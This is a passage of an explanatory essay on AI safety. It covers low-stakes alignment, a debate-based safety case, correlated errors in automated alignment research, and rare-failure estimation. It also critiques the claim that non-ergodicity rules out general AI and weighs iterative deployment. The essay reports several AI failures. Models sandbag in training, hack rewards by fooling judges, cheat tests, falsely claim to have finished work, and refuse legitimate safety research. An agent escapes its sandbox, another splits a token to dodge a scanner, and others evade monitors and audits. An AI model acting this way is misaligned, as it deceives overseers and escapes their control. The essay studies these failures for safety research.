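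Christiano measures how much expected value a decision destroys, assuming that an aligned system makes every later decision. If an aligned system could achieve 100 units, and the first decision lowers the best achievable total to 99 and the second lowers it to 97, the two decisions destroy 1 and 2 units. This measure counts permanent consequences in full, unlike regret measured only from the state an agent has already reached. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a wrong choice loses all the later points, so ρ is about T and the setting fails the condition.

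The √T comes from a theorem about convex problems, in which a learner that keeps going downhill ends up at the lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Christiano has no proof for real models. He still expects similar behaviour, because any difficulty training has in finding the best model should also hold back the aligned system in the comparison.

The limit also assumes a perfect objective. If the objective misses errors in a fraction ε of decisions, the system can lose up to another ρεT. For example, if it misses one error per 10,000 decisions and each error loses at most 1 unit, the system loses at most another 100 units over a million decisions. Retraining can't remove errors that the objective doesn't detect, so this loss does not shrink relative to T. But losing 100 units over a million decisions is easy to tolerate.

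The same error rate gives no protection if a single error can cause total loss. It also doesn't determine which decisions are wrong, as the next table shows for the same million decisions.

| Decisions where an error is fatal | Where the errors fall | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Anywhere | Practically 100% |
| 100 of them | At random | 1% |
| 100 of them | On exactly those 100 | 100% |

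A developer who knows only the average can't tell the second row from the third. Errors might well fall on the dangerous decisions, because these are often unusual and a model has little training on unusual cases. A model that was waiting for an opportunity to do harm would also make its errors on those decisions.

### A safety case that depends on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The imagined agent is slightly better than people at this research, so people can't reliably judge its work unaided. The sketch uses Christiano's low-stakes condition.

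Debate training, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is one possible remedy. One copy of a model proposes an answer and another looks for flaws in it. A judge, either a person or a model that imitates one, picks the winning copy, which training then rewards. The two copies usually pursue one disputed point at a time, so the judge assesses a small claim rather than a whole research paper. Proponents hope that correct answers win, because an equally able opponent can expose wrong ones.

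The sketch makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can, so that neither side could win much more often by changing its policy.
2. When both sides debate that well, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

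Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques don't make this a strong argument. The first claim requires evidence that a model isn't deliberately holding back in training, and nobody yet knows how to get it. The worry is realistic, because in *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively, and those models resisted later reinforcement learning while still doing well on related tasks.

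The second claim fails if a debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer form of debate from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover divides its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability, so it doesn't have to find the false one. Suppose one claim in 100 is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 99%. If the conclusion requires all 100 to be true and their errors are independent, its probability is only 37%. The method gives no answer when small changes in the probabilities would change the result, so it may be safe but unhelpful on many questions. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, ran the first end-to-end trial with language models and report misaligned incentives, even though they designed the rewards to fit the theory.

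A simpler form of debate has done better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. When the model trained alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy stayed near its peak.

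| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of what was lost by using the weak judge. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because otherwise it too learned to fool the judge. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques that used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict against the solution.

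These results support debate as a way to improve a training signal. But a quarter of the answers were still wrong, which is far from a small ε. Many of these errors were probably honest failures on hard problems, but they would still count because the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. A computer could also check the answers to these problems, which is rarely possible in research on whether an AI system is safe.

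### What one error in ten thousand allows a research agent to do

Even if the first three claims are true, they limit only how often the agent is wrong. Debate failed to catch the remaining errors, and Buhl and colleagues treat each one as though a skilled adversary had chosen it. The fourth claim therefore has to provide all the protection against catastrophe.

They give several reasons why they think AI research can satisfy it. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one or two weeks of human work. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The agent gets only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, and the authors expect people to be less biased about such questions. The agent can do harm through its papers, through malicious code or by escaping, and the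 sketch works through the case of harmful papers.

To sabotage a piece of research, the agent would have to take at least Z bad actions in a single run. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and one in 10,000 is bad, so a run contains one bad action on average. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of sabotage depends heavily on Z. At two runs a day, the agent completes 730 runs a year.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance in one run | Chance at least once in a year |
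|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Practically 100% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 93% |
| 10 | One in 9 million | One in 12,000 |

The safety case needs a good estimate of Z, which Buhl and colleagues would get from experts who think through how sabotage could happen. Z might also fall as the agent becomes more capable. A scheming agent's errors need not be independent, so if ε holds only on average over the year, all 730 expected errors could occur in a few runs.

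The setting also stays low-stakes only if its rules hold. That is hardly a safe assumption, since in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into another company's platform. Buhl and colleagues list interference with the resets among the things that could defeat their argument, along with statements that mislead without being strictly false. They were working on "unexploitable search", a way to stop an agent that can choose between acceptable answers from using that choice to pursue a goal of its own.

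### Small errors and one large decision

Christiano himself thinks low-stakes settings can be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could not suddenly seize power there, but things could still get worse in a thousand small ways that people don't understand. If people lost 0.1% of their remaining influence at each step (an invented figure), they would have 37% of it left after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. Retraining would not help if every step was acceptable under the objective.

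Small errors can add up to a large one much faster in research, because people use many results to make one decision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers judge whether the next is safe to deploy. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the debate sketch. They now argue that researchers following such a plan could approve a dangerously misaligned system even if no agent attempts sabotage.

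They give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next agent is not scheming. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%. That is about half a million times as high, even though each paper still has a 20% chance of being wrong.

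Resetting the data centre deletes the agent's files, but this danger remains because the researchers keep the papers and build on them. The agents can cause it without coordinating, since copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. The calculation in the debate sketch covers a single run and doesn't extend to a decision based on hundreds of runs.

Human researchers make correlated mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. The mistake could last for decades without serious harm because no irreversible decision depended on the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't find their errors as safely, because they may discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after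 a company has deployed a misaligned system.

They also expect AI research to contain errors that are harder to spot. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also produce far more work than people can check carefully. They report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. People can catch many such errors today, but catching them gets harder when nobody knows the right answer.

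This is a serious problem for the fourth claim as an argument about a whole research programme. Many tolerable errors can add up to one irreversible decision, even when the error rate per action is low. The claim is more plausible for research whose results people can test safely before relying on them.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is more hopeful for this reason. It proposes first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help automate the rest. The first step has begun. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and they also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models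 up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured all ten problems, whereas no benchmark exists for whether a body of research justifies deploying a new kind of system.

Tests for sabotage don't address Bowkis and colleagues' argument, which doesn't require models to have bad intentions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants on safety research tasks. They found no confirmed sabotage, which is good news about the models' intentions, though two of the models often refused to help.

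Some researchers think people could recover from a mistaken deployment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. If he is right, ρ is much smaller than Bowkis and colleagues fear, because people could withdraw a misaligned model after deploying it. But his reasons mostly concern a sudden takeover by one model, so they are less reassuring about Christiano's slow decline or about several companies relying on systems with the same undetected fault.

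### When one error is too many

Buhl and colleagues accept that the low-stakes assumption will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Their third claim would then fail along with the fourth, because developers can't rely on retraining after an error if the first error may be fatal. They suggest two ideas for such cases but say they are far from confident in either.

One approach is to apply debate to possible actions before the agent takes any of them. The agent would generate many candidates, which might reduce the expected loss well below what ε allows for a single action. This works best if the candidates' errors are independent, but candidates from one model may share a fault, as the ten papers did.

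The other idea is to reuse the evidence for the first two claims. Showing that a model isn't holding back may require a way to find situations in which it would behave badly, and developers could train on those situations in advance. Buhl and colleagues also think the errors people fail to catch may tend to be less serious. If so, errors would rarely be fatal, but the safety case would need evidence for that.

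Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) made an earlier attempt to find bad situations in advance, and their work shows how hard the problem is. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, they defined the goal as avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while still performing well on average. They used story continuations in which somebody gets hurt as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. They trained a classifier to block such continuations, paid people to find injuries it missed, and retrained it on those examples.

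| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with a search tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The two classifiers performed equally well on the ordinary test, although one was about twice as hard to break. Average performance was therefore a poor guide to how they would do against someone looking for failures. A determined person could still break the more robust one in under an hour.

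Adversarial training has since become a common defence for language models, but *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that safety-trained models remain vulnerable to altered versions of harmful requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) recommends spending a limited training budget on the prompts most likely to cause harmful output, rather than on extremely unlikely ones. That is sensible when harms are limited and frequent, but a developer also has to worry about the unlikely prompts when one failure could be fatal.

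Ordinary testing can't establish that failures are rare enough. If a system passes N independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/N. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites aviation, where the target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers treat the figure as a target for their safety argument rather than a measured rate.

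Researchers have therefore begun to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a limited set of questions to predict the highest probability of a bad answer across a much larger set. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also estimates the probability of very rare failures. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages for prompts that cause increasingly severe behaviour, while tracking how probable those prompts are. In tests on 12 models, they needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of responses that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. But this probability applies to prompts from a distribution that they constructed with another model. Before relying on it, a developer would have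 to show that the prompts a system receives in use, including those from people trying to cause a failure, come from a similar distribution.

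## The claim that a non-ergodic world puts general AI out of reach

Tests can show developers how an AI system will behave later only if later situations resemble the tests. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that this condition always fails where intelligence is needed. They say that minds and societies are non-ergodic, so nobody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches human general intelligence, and nobody needs to fear it. They first argued this in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Saba (2022), in a review of the same title, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-like AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument and answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

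### From complex systems to impossible machines

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations, from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, react differently in different contexts and have no stable set of possible states. They count the human organism, in its natural and social environment, as complex. They argue that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so no computer can reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can adequately model. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a machine can at best emulate part of the mind, as a forecast emulates part of the weather.

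They argue from ergodicity that an adequate model will never be available. They define it for systems in which the probability of being in any given set of states doesn't change over time. Such a system is ergodic if every set of states that it never enters or leaves has probability 0 or 1, so it can't split into separate regions. A process is non-ergodic for some quantity, such as wealth, if the time average doesn't exist or has a positive probability of differing from the ensemble average.

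They then turn to machine learning. Training looks for a model f with a low average loss on n examples, known as the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer f(xᵢ) is when the right answer is yᵢ. Developers use the formula to estimate the true risk, which is the expected loss on the cases the model will meet in use. The estimate is good if there are enough examples and they come from the same distribution as those cases. According to Landgrebe and Smith, a non-ergodic process makes the two distributions differ, so even excellent test results don't guarantee that the model will perform well in future. They argue that human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, and conclude that no sample of either can be adequate.

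### Non-ergodic data that a machine can learn from

This conclusion doesn't follow from their own definition. If the probability of each set of states stays the same over time, the distribution can't change between training and use, whether or not the system is ergodic.

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic, since the ensemble average is 50% heads but the share of heads in every history settles at either 90% or 10%. A learner who knows what is in the bag can still predict the tosses well. The learner gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss, 82% after seeing one head and 89% after seeing two.

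The coins illustrate a general theorem. Any process whose probabilities stay the same over time is a mixture of ergodic processes, and each history comes from only one of them. The frequencies along a single history almost always reveal which one, as *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) explains. In *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013), Shalizi and Kontorovich conclude from this that a machine learning system only needs to predict how its own history continues. They prove that if a certain number of examples is enough for every ergodic process in a class, the same number is enough for any mixture of them. They also point out that some ergodic processes converge so slowly that no fixed number of examples is enough, so ergodicity doesn't guarantee successful learning.

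Language models seem to benefit from non-ergodic data. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues trained small models on artificial sequences, some from non-ergodic sources. The models' errors fell as they read more of a sequence, along the curve the theory predicted. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which source it is reading, much as the learner infers which coin is being used. The researchers argue that this is why language models can adapt to a prompt without retraining. Their result covers only sequences like those in the training data.

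A change of distribution (distribution shift) can also happen in an ergodic process. The weather in Oz is ergodic, but someone who records only the days that follow rain will estimate the chance of rain at 50% rather than 40%.

| Process | Later data resemble the sample | Later data differ from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Oz, recorded every day for years | Oz, recorded only on days after rain |
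| Non-ergodic | One coin from the bag, for practice and for the test | One coin for practice, the other for the test |

Non-ergodicity causes a shift only in the last case, because there the learner moves from one history to another. But there is only one human history, and AI systems are both trained and used in it.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with the coin gamble that Peters made famous. Its rules never change, so anyone who watches 1,000 tosses can estimate the chance of heads to within about three percentage points. Distribution shift can still make a badly designed model fail. A model that learned to predict wealth in dollars might fail once wealth fell below anything in its training data, while one that learned to predict the percentage change would not. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they say lack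 recurring patterns, so their argument depends on that lack of patterns and non-ergodicity adds nothing to it.

### When the rules themselves change

Landgrebe and Smith have a better argument that does not rely on the word "ergodic". The *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023), in the journal *Dialectica*, summarises the book as saying that complex systems can acquire new kinds of elements and interactions. Societies plainly do this. Training a model on last century's commerce would teach it nothing about online fraud, however much data from that century were used.

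A system can still work well without a guarantee. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and no event's probability differs by more than five percentage points between training and use. A model with a true risk of 2% in training conditions then has a risk of at most 7% in use. Even a total change in the inputs may do no harm if the model has learned a rule that still applies. For example, a long-division program gives correct answers for numbers nobody has divided before.

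The empirical risk formula also describes a model that stops learning, but real systems can read new documents, run experiments and be trained further. For AGI to be impossible, the world would have to change in ways that no learning system could follow, and it is hard to see how people would manage in such a world.

### What the argument would prove about people

People also learn from a single history, and nothing in the step from empirical to true risk is specific to computers. If that step showed that no machine can cope with new conditions, it would also show that no person who relies on experience can.

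Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But people have had years of preparation in childhood, and they often do badly in really new conditions, such as a first drive on ice. The claim that brains have some further ability that no algorithm could have needs its own argument. Landgrebe and Smith can't appeal to anything non-physical, because they are strict materialists.

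In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) disputes the book's claim that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks. He asks why a machine would need exact predictions when people get by without them. Human drivers aren't perfect either, he argues, and a self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents. He also rejects the premise that human-level intelligence requires emulating the brain, since most AI researchers just want a system that does the job.

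Rapaport also objects that the book shows at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. Smith came close to saying so himself in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), where he said that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. The 2026 paper goes further, claiming without proof that the human mind can't create such mathematics, even with the help of computers.

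Some critics appeal to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it applies only to a fixed function. The first point is correct, but the second is weaker, because a person's reactions can change with circumstances while the function from circumstances to reactions stays the same.

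Other critics argue from physics that a powerful enough computer could simulate a brain, since a brain is a physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of some 10²⁶ particles. They are right that the argument gives engineers no way to build anything. But they add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and not predict an open environment. Granting an exact simulation concedes too much, because a simulated person who reacted to new situations as well as the original would be intelligent by their own definition, and the original can't predict an open environment either.

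### Benchmarks and problems without known answers

Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss AI systems' high scores on standard tests, and many of their complaints are fair. Models train on much of the web, where test questions and answers often appear. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. When a harder successor built partly from private code came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of this gap exists because the newer test is harder.

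The same audit gives a reason to think scores were too low. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty tests don't prove their thesis. But they predict that tests built from constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.) Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and most long sentences that users type are new, yet language models cope with many of them. The prediction is more interesting if it means that machines can't solve new kinds of problems.

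Open problems in mathematics are a good test of that, because nobody has a solution that could leak into the training data. On October 18, 2026, nine days after the date on Landgrebe and Smith's paper, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later. OpenAI published both that month with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about the shortest routes between corners of high-dimensional shapes. The disproof also passed Lean's checks. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the question one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

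Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and is therefore a logic system. That would protect their thesis about open-ended environments, but their prediction about unfamiliar material would still be wrong.

Results from practical work are more mixed. The evaluation group METR measures the time horizons of AI systems. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours, measured on new and harder tasks, by November 2026.

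The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) changed how the human times enter the calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) adds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the same proportional increase in human time does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

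AI systems do less well on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives figures for work inside OpenAI.

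| Work | Share AI agents completed |
|---|---|
| Checks on training runs | 79% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours, without help | 46% |
| Complex programming for running trained models | 25% |
| Designing an evaluation that METR staff found useful | None |

Reliability is a particular weakness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares two estimates of the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data.

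Landgrebe and Smith would expect a gap like this between tidy tests and messy work. But their claim that general AI is impossible implies a limit on performance, and these figures don't show one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents are taking on more complex research tasks and succeeding at them more often, though people still set the priorities. An agent that completes nearly half of a laboratory's multi-hour research tasks is handling a good deal that was not in its training data.

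### Unfamiliar conditions as a reason for concern

Landgrebe and Smith are right that good behaviour in the past is weak evidence about behaviour in new conditions. As an invented example, suppose a system fails once in 10,000 familiar cases but once in ten unfamiliar ones, and 1% of the cases it meets are unfamiliar. Its overall failure rate is then 11 times the rate measured on familiar cases, and about nine in ten of its failures come from the unfamiliar 1%.

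Even if a non-ergodic world puts general AI out of reach, that is a poor reason to stop worrying about AI. A system can do great damage without matching people at everything, and one that is capable in most situations but unpredictable in new ones may be more dangerous than an incapable one, because people will trust it with more. The doubt about whether anyone can predict how a model will act in a changing society also applies to safety tests, which sample from known conditions just as capability tests do. If that doubt is justified, nobody can predict that the model will stay harmless as society changes.

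## Learning about AI's harms by deploying it

AI companies release models without being able to predict everything those models will do. Many defend this by saying that people learn about the risks from use. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. The company releases a series of increasingly capable systems, watches what goes wrong, and corrects it before the next release. This policy makes sense only if the mistakes can be corrected.

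### The case for trial and error

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* justifies the policy by comparing two views of AI progress. If AGI arrives in one sudden jump, developers can only practise for that moment, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to need. OpenAI says it reasoned this way when it initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. Developers can then learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

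Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to Fortune (2025), he replied that the company was already practicing iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each stage. If he is right, OpenAI did not have to choose between being cautious and learning from use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that the company discovered by giving some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's rules specified a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then made the public submission. In another case, it split an access token into two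 pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those still missed to be minor.

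The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for trial and error. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. That would leave time to notice harms and respond. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from damage, instead of trying to prevent every dangerous use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

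In *Putting up Bumpers*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposes applying trial and error to alignment itself. Developers would train a model and then audit it with about six largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. Bowman thinks a deep theory of alignment is unlikely to arrive in time, and that developers can manage without one as long as they can detect misalignment before it does unrecoverable harm.

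He acknowledges that repeated attempts weaken the tests. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may end up with one that is good at evading the tests. How much this matters depends on how often training succeeds. If each attempt is independent, every aligned model passes, and the audits catch a fixed share of misaligned ones, then a model that passes is more likely to be misaligned when training rarely succeeds.

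| Attempts that produce an aligned model | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned, if audits catch 95% | The same, if audits catch 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 9% |

In the last row, developers using the weaker audits would need about 17 attempts on average, compared with two in the first row. A long series of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the eventual success. Bowman similarly says that developers who keep failing in consistent ways should change plans. He also limits the plan to systems of roughly human-expert ability, because a system far better than people at AI safety research might find ways around the audits that no human tester would think of.

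### The attempt that has to succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about AI, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone. They can't rely on trial and error at that point, because if they fail, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. With unlimited retries, he expects that researchers would solve alignment as they have solved other hard problems.

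Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare AI with space probes, which engineers can test at length on the ground but can't reach after launch. Probes have been lost to faults that would have been easy to fix on Earth.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth adds that iteration can fail without a sudden jump in ability. People may not notice a problem, or their training may teach a system to hide problems. He concludes that researchers should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails, since people will probably avoid disaster in the others anyway. His argument is about where extra research would help most, and it doesn't show that such cases are likely. It also assumes that people will iterate competently whenever iteration could work.

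*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes the argument in more detail. Christiano and others hope that an AI system that is roughly corrigible, or willing to be corrected, will help people make it more so. The essay compares this approach to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builder can find and fix leaks and drag right away, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, which can't be tested on the lake. A builder who fixes only the faults that appear there will run out of faults to fix long before the ship is ready.

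The essay's equivalent of the storm is an AI system that has completed ten large research projects, changed its own design with its developers' approval and thought hard about its own aims. Such a system might discover a desire that it had no reason to consider until it could fulfil it. The essay argues that testing the system continuously through each stage would not help much, because a very capable system may know when it is being tested. Training on each observed failure may also remove the evidence of a fault without removing the fault. The essay accepts that iteration improves the odds but estimates that this approach is almost certain to fail. The estimate comes from imagining hidden flaws and judging how plausible each one is, a method that the essay says could exaggerate the danger.

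Christiano had replied to the general argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that some attempt will be the first critical one, but argues that researchers can still learn a great deal from earlier failures. Engineers who get only one launch of a probe can still test its parts thousands of times and study the records of previous missions.

Real shipbuilders could learn from storms because a storm sank some ships and left others, so they could use what they learned on the next ones. Yudkowsky fears a first AI failure that would be like losing the whole fleet. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much damage the first serious failure would do, and knowing whether AI progresses gradually or suddenly doesn't settle that. Even if AI improves gradually, it may still fail suddenly and catastrophically. Gradual progress does help if there are visible warning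 signs first and somebody is monitoring them.

### Gans's two-period model

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans studies when deploying AI to learn about its harms is worth the risk. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Adoption runs from 0 (none) to 1 (everywhere), and each unit brings a benefit b. If AI turns out to be harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful and discounts the second period by δ.

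If AI is harmful, the planner has probability x₁ of finding out after the first period, where x₁ is that period's adoption level, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Gans considers one case in which the planner can abandon AI after learning that it is harmful, and another in which adoption can't be reduced, so second-period adoption, x₂, must be at least x₁.

If b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, then without learning the planner should adopt AI only if μ is below one third, the value at which the expected damage 3μ equals the benefit.

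Now suppose adoption is reversible. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 3μ. In the second period, the planner continues only if AI has proved harmless, which adds 0.9(1 − μ). The total is 1.9 − 3.9μ, which is positive when μ is below about 0.487. At μ = 0.4, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.54 in the second, so it is worth accepting the initial loss to learn whether AI is harmful.

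If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to keep x₁ even after learning that AI is harmful. That costs 2x₁ in the second period, and the planner learns the bad news with probability μx₁, so the expected discounted cost is 1.8μx₁². Provided that the planner would go on to full adoption after good news, the expected value of both periods is

(1 − 1.2μ)x₁ − 1.8μx₁² + 0.9(1 − 3μ).

This is highest at x₁ = (1 − 1.2μ)/(3.6μ). Full adoption is best when μ is at most 0.208, because the formula then gives 1 or more. As μ rises further, the best level of adoption falls steadily, reaching 0.41 at μ = 0.375. Beyond that point the total becomes negative, and the planner does better by adopting nothing.

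| Probability that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption, no learning | With learning, reversible | With learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 35% | 0 | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 55% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Some formulas in the January 2024 draft don't follow from its payoffs. A wrong sign puts the reversible limit at 0.905 instead of 0.487, and the draft recommends partial adoption up to 0.424, although it has a negative expected value above 0.375. Gans's 2025 journal version keeps the qualitative conclusion that learning from real use generally favours faster adoption, more so when adoption can be undone.)

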